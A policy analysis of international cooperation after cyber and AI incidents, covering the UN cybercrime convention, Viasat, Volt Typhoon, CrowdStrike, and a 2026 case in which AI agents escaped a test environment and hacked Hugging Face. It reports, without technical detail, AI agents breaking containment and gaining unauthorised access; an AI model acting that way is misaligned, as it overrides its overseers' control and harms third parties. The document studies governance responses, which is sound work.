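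Russia wanted a UN treaty that also covered "subversion" and discrediting the authorities, but ended up with a text on offences such as hacking and fraud, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet.

The convention requires members to criminalise acts such as breaking into computers, tampering with data, online fraud and distributing child sexual abuse material. They must give their police powers to preserve, search and seize electronic data. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence of any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not the offender attacked a computer. Each member must name a contact who is reachable at all hours, whereas naming a contact for the UN directory is voluntary.

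Under one duty that bears directly on ransomware, a member that refuses to extradite its own citizen must, on request, put the case before its own prosecutors. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so if it joined, it would owe other members help similar to what it gave the United States in January 2022, when it raided the REvil gang. The United States could not claim that help because it has not signed.

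Rights groups object most strongly to the rule on evidence. Some governments punish criticism or homosexuality with more than four years in prison, and could use the rule to ask other countries for data on people they want to prosecute. Technology companies warned that governments could demand users' data in secret and that the treaty does too little to protect researchers who probe systems for flaws. Defenders reply that the convention refers to human rights and lets a state refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for political opinions. That safeguard depends on the government receiving the request, so it protects a dissident whose data is in Norway much better than one whose data is with an ally of the government pursuing them.

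Far more states have signed the UN Cybercrime Convention than have ratified it. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, counted 72 states that signed in Hanoi in October 2025 and expected the convention to soon get the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force. By 4 December 2026 it had 96 signatories, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members, but only three ratifications (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*).

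The three are Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, and all of them refused to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Qatar also rejected the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying they conflict with Islamic law and its own legislation. Russia plans to send the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with its own reservations.

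Governments are already arguing about what to add to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes China's proposal to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI, and a longer Russian list that includes extremism and offences involving historical content. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap before anyone creates new offences. Delegates meet in January to consider whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol. They have also failed to agree on how far outside organisations may take part in the members' meetings.

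The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties to the older Budapest Convention as of 2 June 2026. For now, a state that wants legally binding cooperation on cybercrime is likely to rely on that treaty.

### What states did in the meantime

About an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine on 24 February 2022, attackers broke into the network that controlled a satellite internet service run by the American company Viasat. They sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems. Ukraine's armed forces used the service, as did households across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote access to 5,800 wind turbines, which kept generating electricity.

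That May the United States, Britain and the EU blamed Russia for the attack. Most governments that condemned NotPetya in 2018 had not mentioned the UN norms. This time the EU said that Russia had acted against expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. Citing the norms to accuse a state was a modest gain. But they fit this attack poorly, because they apply in peacetime, and in war a network that an army uses can be a lawful target.

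Volt Typhoon exposed a different gap in the norm, which forbids activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure but not hidden access that has yet to cause damage. Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to Chinese hackers it found in American infrastructure in 2023, including in Guam, where the United States has large military bases. They mostly used administrative tools already on the machines, which made them hard to notice. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies reported that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The targets included energy, water and transport systems with little intelligence value, so the agencies concluded that China was preparing to disrupt them in a conflict. China denied involvement.

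Salt Typhoon, which became public in 2024, was closer to ordinary spying. Chinese hackers entered at least nine American telecommunications companies, collected call records and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries published joint advice on finding the intruders, and the FBI said the campaign had affected about 80 countries. As with SolarWinds, no agreed norm clearly prohibited it.

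The American response to Salt Typhoon was also short-lived. In January 2025 the telecommunications regulator ruled that companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November under new leadership. Washington reportedly dropped plans for further sanctions in order to protect a trade truce with China.

Two later operations came closer to what the norms were supposed to prevent. On 29 December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at about thirty wind and solar farms in Poland and tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. Power and heat stayed on. Polish officials and security companies blamed Russia but disagreed over which Russian group was responsible.

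Five days later, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas during which parts of the city lost power. President Trump suggested that American expertise had caused the blackout, and press reports later attributed it to a cyber operation. If that is right, a government that had championed the norm on critical infrastructure in 2015 cut power to part of a foreign capital. The US government could reply that the norm covers only activity that breaches international law. Whether the raid was legal is disputed, so the norm cannot settle whether the blackout was permissible.

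### An outage with no attacker

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Its software runs in the core of Windows, so an error there can crash the whole computer. The update made the program look for data that was not there, and computers around the world crashed and could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

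Microsoft estimated that the fault hit 8.5 million computers, about forty times the usual estimate for WannaCry. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike admitted the mistake within hours and later published a detailed technical explanation, and nobody disputed the cause. Even so, no government appears to have made a serious proposal for international rules, for instance on releasing critical updates in stages. This suggests that uncertainty about blame is not the main obstacle to agreement after cyber incidents. The airline Delta sued CrowdStrike, and a committee of the US Congress questioned one of its executives. CrowdStrike gave customers more control over when updates arrive, and Microsoft began changing Windows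 so that security products would not have to run in its core. The EU passed a law on the security of digital products that October, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2022.

There are several plausible reasons. The companies involved could fix the problem themselves, and customers could seek compensation in court. No government had wronged another. The UN talks were about hostile acts, and the threats listed in the 2025 report come from malicious use, so a bad update had no obvious place on the agenda. In 1986 Chernobyl's neighbours needed information that only Moscow could give them, and a treaty could oblige a government to provide it. CrowdStrike, by contrast, told its customers what had happened on the same day. Clear blame may help governments agree, but they must also need something from one another that only an agreement can secure.

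### Whether informality works

None of the three UN arrangements was a response to an incident, so they do poorly on the test of cause. Their strength is their membership, since Russia, China, Iran and the United States all have seats in the Mechanism, and Russia, China and Iran have also signed the cybercrime convention. Once in force, the convention would commit states to much more than the directory does. It is too early to judge how long any of the three will last.

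*The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, an article in *Contemporary Security Policy*, supports a more favourable view of the record. It defines informal institutions as those without a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat, which can therefore produce only non-binding guidelines. Such bodies supplement a treaty in many fields, but the article argues that in cyber security they have driven the whole system, and that they can shape what states expect of one another even without formal rules.

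The article gives two reasons why governments keep choosing them. The first is the old rivalry between Western states and the camp led by Russia and China, which still disagree over control of information and limits on American operations. India, Brazil and South Africa belong to neither camp, so both court them. The second is that private companies own much of the network and set technical standards that governments then accept. States also borrow from texts by private groups of lawyers, such as the *Tallinn Manual*, when they state their own legal views.

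This explains well why the talks survived the war in Ukraine. A treaty conference would probably have stalled, but delegates could keep approving texts that required little of them. It also fits the Counter Ransomware Initiative, whose members began sharing information without a treaty, and the EU's appeal to the norms after the Viasat attack.

But the main objection to voluntary norms is also that they are easy to endorse. Governments can endorse them every year without changing what their hackers do, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about shallow treaties applies even more strongly to them. Russia also argues that voluntary norms are not enough, though its motives are different. During the working group's talks, it circulated an updated outline of a binding treaty on information security, co-sponsored by Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela.

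The evidence favours the critics on restraint. Between 2022 and 2026 the most capable states kept entering foreign infrastructure, and in at least one case they damaged equipment in several countries at once. No government has publicly described cancelling an operation because of the norms, though nobody can rule out that they prevented something worse. The case for informality is stronger on sharing warnings and training officials, where governments give up little by taking part. Binding rules on states' own operations might not have done better, since any government able to carry out such operations could have refused to sign or, as with the nuclear convention, decided for itself whether the rule applied.

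## The first international responses to an AI incident, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking exercise got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world. Hugging Face suffered the direct harm, but the agents stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

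*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that many people called the attack a warning shot, because similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have done far more damage. The incident was only loosely cross-border, since one American company's models had attacked another American company. No foreign government was in the position of Sweden after Chernobyl, which had fallout on its own territory and a neighbour to question about it. The threat was more international than the harm, because developers in many countries, including China, publish their models through Hugging Face.

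Over the next five months, authorities in the United States and Europe opened cases directly concerning escaped AI agents. Governments also announced several international measures, but did not cite the July incident as a reason in their published statements.

### Lawsuits and inquiries

The FBI was involved by 25 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), and Alabama had opened an investigation by late August, according to its *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Both entries are AI-generated summaries, so they are fairly weak evidence for details. California's response is better documented. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

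California already had a law on reporting AI safety incidents, and New York had passed one, but neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. According to Booth, both laws apply only to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the attack, and that companies including OpenAI had lobbied to weaken it. OpenAI's disclosure was therefore voluntary. This matters for any international warning system, because a government cannot warn others about an incident that a company has not reported to it.

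The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, another AI company. According to CBS News, the inquiry had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The July attack may be one reason for the inquiry, but the inquiry covers much more than the attack.

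By mid-October, the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

The Commission could act because of the EU's AI Act, which it proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Since 2 August 2026 the Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research, and that testing a model before release counts as research. If the Commission overcomes that objection, it can demand answers from an American company about an accident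 in an American test. Most other foreign governments have no comparable power, and the EU has it only because its members agreed on the law before they knew what the first serious case would be.

All of these authorities are applying powers they already had, except perhaps Alabama, whose legal basis is unclear. Their inquiries could change how companies test models, but none involves a promise from one government to another.

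### The UN's bad timing

In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented its first findings a few days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The Dialogue closed on 7 July, and according to the OECD the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, too late for governments to discuss it there. The next Dialogue is not due until 2027.

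The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence could respond sooner, through thematic briefs. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a body that documents where scientists agree and disagree, and that should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The United Nations announced with the report that the panel would also issue briefs as the technology changed. This plan predated the incident, so a later brief on the dangers of AI agents would show at most that the incident had influenced the choice of subject.

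The panel can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which they lacked after COVID-19. But its mandate is scientific, so it cannot draft a treaty as the IAEA did in 1986, and the mandate gives it no role in handling emergencies.

### A dialogue agreed in May

In September 2026, the United States and China went further than the UN by agreeing to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The channel came out of a wider dialogue on AI that the two governments had planned before July.

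President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump confirmed in July that the leaders had discussed AI on that trip. A Chinese assessment from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. Specialists writing for DigiChina, a Stanford forum, were more cautious in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

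American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office.

Reuters first reported the plan for the new dialogue on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack (Asia Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side, and the agenda already included models that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Officials had probably settled much of this without the incident in mind, since OpenAI's role had only just become public.

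The Chinese statement of May mentions a dialogue but no alert system. That idea became public on 20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, at JPMorgan's headquarters in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject China most wanted to reopen.

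China did not respond to the proposal at first. On 24 September its commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during that week's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi arrived at the White House the same day.

### What the two texts promise

Each government published its own account of the summit. The table compares what they wrote about AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) by the news site ChinaTechNews.

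| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Both countries "established" them | Both sides agreed on establishing them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
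| Channel for incidents | Both countries agreed to establish one | The same |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The two texts agree on substance, partly because neither contains much. Neither requires anyone to report anything, whereas the 1986 nuclear notification convention specifies who must warn whom.

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House announcement that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. American accounts of what Xi agreed to may therefore go further than China's own, which matters when the only account comes from an American official.

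Both governments also made clear that the dialogue should not become the main forum for governing AI worldwide. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan reports that the United States has also asked the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. When a reporter asked Guo on 28 September whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Guo answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

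At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). They announced no such document for AI incidents. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Wu that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make relations less dependent on the two leaders.

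### What was settled by December

In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said the two countries had an AI dialogue and were still setting up a direct channel for promptly warning each other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to exchange good practices for testing advanced models.

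A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary listed neither subject. Bessent's phrase about national security events is the closest thing to a threshold, but it comes from the American proposal, not the agreed text.

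It is doubtful whether the November dialogue took place as planned. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump argued rules might hold back innovation, while Xi wanted humans to stay in control of the technology. That conversation could count as the promised exchange, since neither text specifies who should attend. But neither government appears to have reported a separate meeting of the officials who would work out staffing and thresholds.

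The July attack illustrates how vague the arrangement is. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not yet know who was responsible, and OpenAI waited five more days to disclose its role. If the channel had been open then, American officials could have told China that autonomous agents were breaking into a site Chinese developers rely on, but it is unclear whether an attack that stole no customer data would have counted as a national security event. China could likewise have treated a similar escape from one of its own companies as a private matter.

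Christopher LaRoche, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, worries more that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for a deliberate attack. This risk is the best argument for the channel even in its present form, since a telephone call explaining that an agent had escaped could prevent retaliation. But the call would help only if the other side believed it, and a government that had carried out a cyberattack would also have an obvious reason to blame a runaway program. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

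Earlier hotlines between the United States and China are not encouraging. Dominican Republic Post's *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera explainer, lists a direct telephone link between the presidents, agreed in 1997, and a military hotline dating from 2008. The military hotline gives each side 48 hours to respond, and American officials have complained that sometimes nobody answers. China declined the American defence secretary's request for a call after the United States shot down a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon in 2023. An AI incident could be over well within 48 hours, so an agreed response time would matter at least as much as the hotline itself.

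### Humans and military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He gave two versions of the promise in the interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). One was that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes, and the other was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

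The second version is much weaker. Few governments would launch a major operation without a human decision anyway, and the promise would not cover a drone that selects its own targets within an operation a general has approved. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). China had publicly called for human control in general, which is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

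The understanding extends what Biden and Xi said about nuclear weapons in 2024 to other military uses, so it may be a real step if China confirms it. It has little to do with the July incident, in which no armed force took part.

### Britain's proposal for the G20

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations should agree on a core principle, that humans must always retain control over AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes four aims:

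- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers should be open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The second aim is close to the lesson that Bores drew from the attack on Hugging Face, but Burnham's office gave two other reasons for the proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had written to Burnham about the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement. And the previous week, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced services offline. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted that attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November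 than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The same announcement shows how much easier it is to act at home. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences, and the government had just set aside another £500 million, partly for testing advanced AI and protecting schools and hospitals. A bill already under way would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The international measures are an offer of the institute's expertise, some draft standards for discussion, and the Compact itself, which has no text.

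The G20 is a sensible place for such an agreement because the United States, China and the EU are all members. But it works by consensus, and the United States has asked it to stay out of governing AI. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027. A compact acceptable to the American government would probably have to avoid anything that looks like regulation, which might leave little beyond the first aim.

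### Other reasons for the US-China channel

The leaders decided in May to hold a dialogue, so the July incident cannot have caused that decision. It more plausibly caused the incident channel, which nobody had mentioned publicly until two months after the attack. Stanciuc cites a September Nikkei report that the American side intended to raise the misuse of AI agents and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. These plans are roughly what one would expect from officials who had followed the July attack closely.

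Officials did not mention the incident in their explanations, however. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, and Kratsios spoke of avoiding shared risks. Diplomats might have avoided naming the incident because it was embarrassing for an American company and the US government was asking China to be open about similar failures. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that the incident played no part.

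Another candidate is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to it, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Booth reports that Anthropic also disclosed that month that the model had gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company realised when a researcher received an email from it. The disclosure came a month before the Beijing summit, so it could have influenced the decision to start a dialogue, whereas the Hugging Face attack could not. But the Chinese statement of May gives no such reason and describes AI only as a matter on which two leading powers need to cooperate.

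Trade diplomacy best explains the timing. The same officials led the AI talks as part of the trade talks, and they reached an agreement in time for a summit whose date was already fixed. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, counts three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, with a fourth due in December. Leaders who meet that often need results to announce. The September summit also extended a trade truce that would otherwise have ended on 10 November. Guo described the AI dialogue as integral to a constructive relationship between the two countries.

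Some Chinese commentators went further and saw the American interest in talks as tactical. In July the columnist Chen Xia, quoted in Asia Times, predicted that the talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that Washington would return to containing China after the midterm elections in early November. The prediction about the clauses was largely accurate. The prediction about containment was partly accurate, because the US Commerce Department tightened access to AI chips on 16 November but Trump still met Xi three days later.

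Public alarm is the hardest cause to separate from the incident. According to ChinaTechNews, the September announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet. The July incident made such warnings easier to believe, so it caused part of the alarm.

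A dialogue on AI would almost certainly have begun in the autumn of 2026 even without the attack on Hugging Face. It is much less certain that the dialogue would have included a channel for incidents. The attack probably made the idea more persuasive, but no draft or official account shows this.

### Three tests, and one that must wait

The incident led directly to California's lawsuit and seems to be a main reason for the European Commission's planned investigations. There is suggestive evidence that it contributed to the US-China channel, but very weak evidence that it contributed to the military understanding or the Manchester Compact. This resembles the aftermath of SolarWinds, when the clearest effects were domestic.

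The channel between Washington and Beijing includes the two governments best placed to prevent a repeat, because American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest AI models. This is a better start than that of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which began without Russia. But the companies run the tests and would know first about an escape, and the published texts place no duty on them. Other countries whose systems might be harmed are also outside the channel. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics in June. Even if the channel had been working, Australia would not have been notified through it.

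The channel modestly passes the novelty test. The two governments had talked about AI before, but they had not promised to set up a way to report AI accidents. They still have not promised to use the channel, so either government could stay silent about an accident and comply fully. The military understanding might add more, depending on which of Bessent's versions is correct. The Manchester Compact cannot be judged on novelty until someone writes it.

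The fourth test, durability, cannot be applied until September 2031, five years after the summit, and the governments have not yet announced that the channel is open. The first evidence will come much sooner. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The two countries' 2015 promise on commercial hacking was in trouble three years later, during a trade war. If the truce lapses and officials still meet to agree on who answers the AI line, that will show that the channel does not depend entirely on the trade talks that produced it.

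## What the record predicts for a major AI incident

The table scores thirteen incidents on the five conditions that, according to a newsletter study of past crises, favour an international agreement. A "standing agency" is a body, such as the IAEA or the WHO, that employs experts in its field and can bring governments together to write binding rules.

| Incident | Harm in several countries | Clear cause | Standing agency | Text ready | Rivals' interests aligned | Result |
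|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes | IAEA | Partly | Partly | Voluntary guidelines and plant reviews |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | IAEA | Yes | Yes, on warnings | **Two binding conventions** |
| SARS, 2003 | Yes | Yes | WHO | Yes | Mostly | **Binding Health Regulations** |
| Estonia, 2007 | No | Disputed | None | Partly | No | NATO policy and research centre |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Barely | Never admitted | None | No | No | None |
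| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | Yes | IAEA | No | No, on costs | Non-binding action plan |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | WHO | No | Partly | WHO emergencies programme |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Yes | Denied | None | No | No | Accusations |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Yes | Denied | None | Partly | No | Joint accusations, EU sanctions |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | Disputed | WHO | Partly | Partly | **Binding amendments**; treaty unfinished |
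| SolarWinds, 2020 | Some | Denied | None | No | No | US sanctions and software rules |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No | Yes | None | Partly | Briefly | Voluntary ransomware coalition |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes | Yes | None | No | Untested | None |

Chernobyl and SARS come closest to meeting all five conditions, and both led to binding rules within three years. This seems to support the study, but anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results, which can influence the entries. The column on rivals' interests is most open to this bias, since the main evidence that Soviet and Western interests aligned over nuclear warnings is that both sides signed. The other columns are less open to it because readers can check them against dated drafts and damage reports.

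All three incidents with binding results fell within the remit of a standing agency, and none of the seven incidents without an agency had a binding result. But Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Ebola also fell under an agency and led only to voluntary measures, so an agency seems close to necessary but far from sufficient. Whether governments cause such incidents on purpose may matter as much. No government wants a reactor to melt down, but governments hack one another deliberately, and one that may want to launch an attack like Stuxnet has a reason to avoid rules.

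### Whether incidents start anything

Wilkinson and colleagues think that crises mostly speed up work already begun. Four past incidents largely fit this view, as each mainly added support for an existing idea. WHO members had been revising their rules for eight years when SARS appeared. The IAEA finished its guidelines a year before Chernobyl, and Estonia proposed its NATO cyber defence centre three years before the 2007 cyberattacks. A task force published its ransomware plan a week before the Colonial Pipeline attack.

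Some cases fit this pattern poorly because the incident started something new. Three Mile Island led American power companies to found an inspection body. After NotPetya, allies jointly accused the attacker, something they had barely tried before. COVID-19 led to the vaccine scheme COVAX within months, and later to a pandemic treaty that had little precedent except an arrangement for flu. The inspection body and the joint accusations have lasted, but COVAX closed within four years and the treaty is not yet open for signature.

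Other cases fit badly because work was under way and the incident did not speed it up. UN experts were already negotiating when WannaCry struck, and their talks collapsed six weeks later. Stuxnet became public as an earlier UN group was finishing, and the decisions that led to later reports mostly did not depend on that disclosure. IAEA staff had wanted a binding safety treaty since the 1960s, but governments did not make its standards legally stricter after Fukushima. Most binding agreements built on an earlier text, but many earlier texts led to no binding agreement even after a serious incident. Studying only the successes therefore overstates how much preparation helps.

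### A base rate

The rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance of an event from a short record. Suppose the event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, and that beforehand every underlying frequency from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely. The chance that it happens in the next case is then

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

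The formula in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a short run of failures does not produce an estimate of zero.

None of the seven cyber incidents led to a binding multilateral agreement, which gives an estimate of (0 + 1) / (7 + 2), or about 11 percent. Three of the six nuclear accidents and outbreaks did, and adding those six raises the estimate to (3 + 1) / (13 + 2), or about 27 percent. Other reasonable ways of counting give very different estimates.

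| What one counts | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cyber incidents | 0 of 7 | 1/9 (11%) |
| Thirteen incidents, only new treaties | 1 of 13 | 2/15 (13%) |
| Seven cyber incidents, with EU sanctions as a binding result of NotPetya | 1 of 7 | 2/9 (22%) |
| Thirteen incidents, any binding rules | 3 of 13 | 4/15 (27%) |
| Only incidents with a standing agency | 3 of 6 | 4/8 (50%) |
| Thirteen incidents, any international measure still in use | 8 of 13 | 9/15 (60%) |
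| Each of the three fields counted once | 2 of 3 | 3/5 (60%) |

The eight measures still in use are the IAEA's plant reviews, the 1986 conventions, the Health Regulations, NATO's centre in Tallinn, the WHO's emergencies programme, joint accusations, the 2024 amendments and the ransomware coalition. Some of them require very little of governments, so the 60 percent figure applies to a much easier target than a treaty.

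The rule also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent and that each has the same chance of success. WannaCry and NotPetya came six weeks apart, used the same stolen code and occurred while the same governments were divided. All seven cyber incidents may reflect one rivalry, and if they are counted as a single failure, the estimate rises to 1/3. In nuclear power, Three Mile Island is counted as a failure, but it led to the guidelines behind the success counted after Chernobyl. There was less left to achieve after Fukushima because of what governments had agreed in 1986.

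Even if the assumptions held, three successes in thirteen cases would leave wide uncertainty, with a 90 percent chance that the underlying success rate is between about 10 and 47 percent.

Which estimate fits AI depends mostly on whether an AI incident would resemble a computer attack or an epidemic. AI has no standing agency, which points towards the lower estimates. However, the cyber record may be a poor guide to how governments would respond to a far more damaging attack. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic effects, mainly because they depend on scarce human experts, and that AI will ease that constraint. If he is right, governments may one day face a cyberattack much worse than any of the seven.

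### The financial crisis and the ozone hole

Optimists can also point to the financial crisis of 2007–08, which erased more than $2 trillion in asset value. In response, the G20 became the main forum for economic policy, the Financial Stability Board replaced a weaker body, and bank regulators agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital against losses. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this response to four things: the crisis hit all major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, the main institutions already existed, and emergency powers let officials act fast. The G20 and the board are still central to financial oversight almost twenty years later.

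Basel III is a strong example of lasting cooperation, but it does not count as a success in the calculation above because it is not a treaty and takes effect only when each country writes it into its own law. That test may be too narrow, since governments have kept up the financial rules better than many treaties. Banking also differs from AI. Governments had licensed and inspected banks for decades before the crisis, so they only had to tighten existing powers. Few governments have such powers over AI developers.

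The ozone case did produce a treaty. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted controls for a decade. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs and has since helped eliminate nearly all of them.

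Governments had adopted a framework treaty on ozone two months before scientists published the discovery of the hole, and the chemical company DuPont was developing profitable substitutes. This supports the view that preparation matters. But the case weakens the claim that cooperation requires a clear cause, because a plausible mechanism was enough for governments to sign the Montreal Protocol before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

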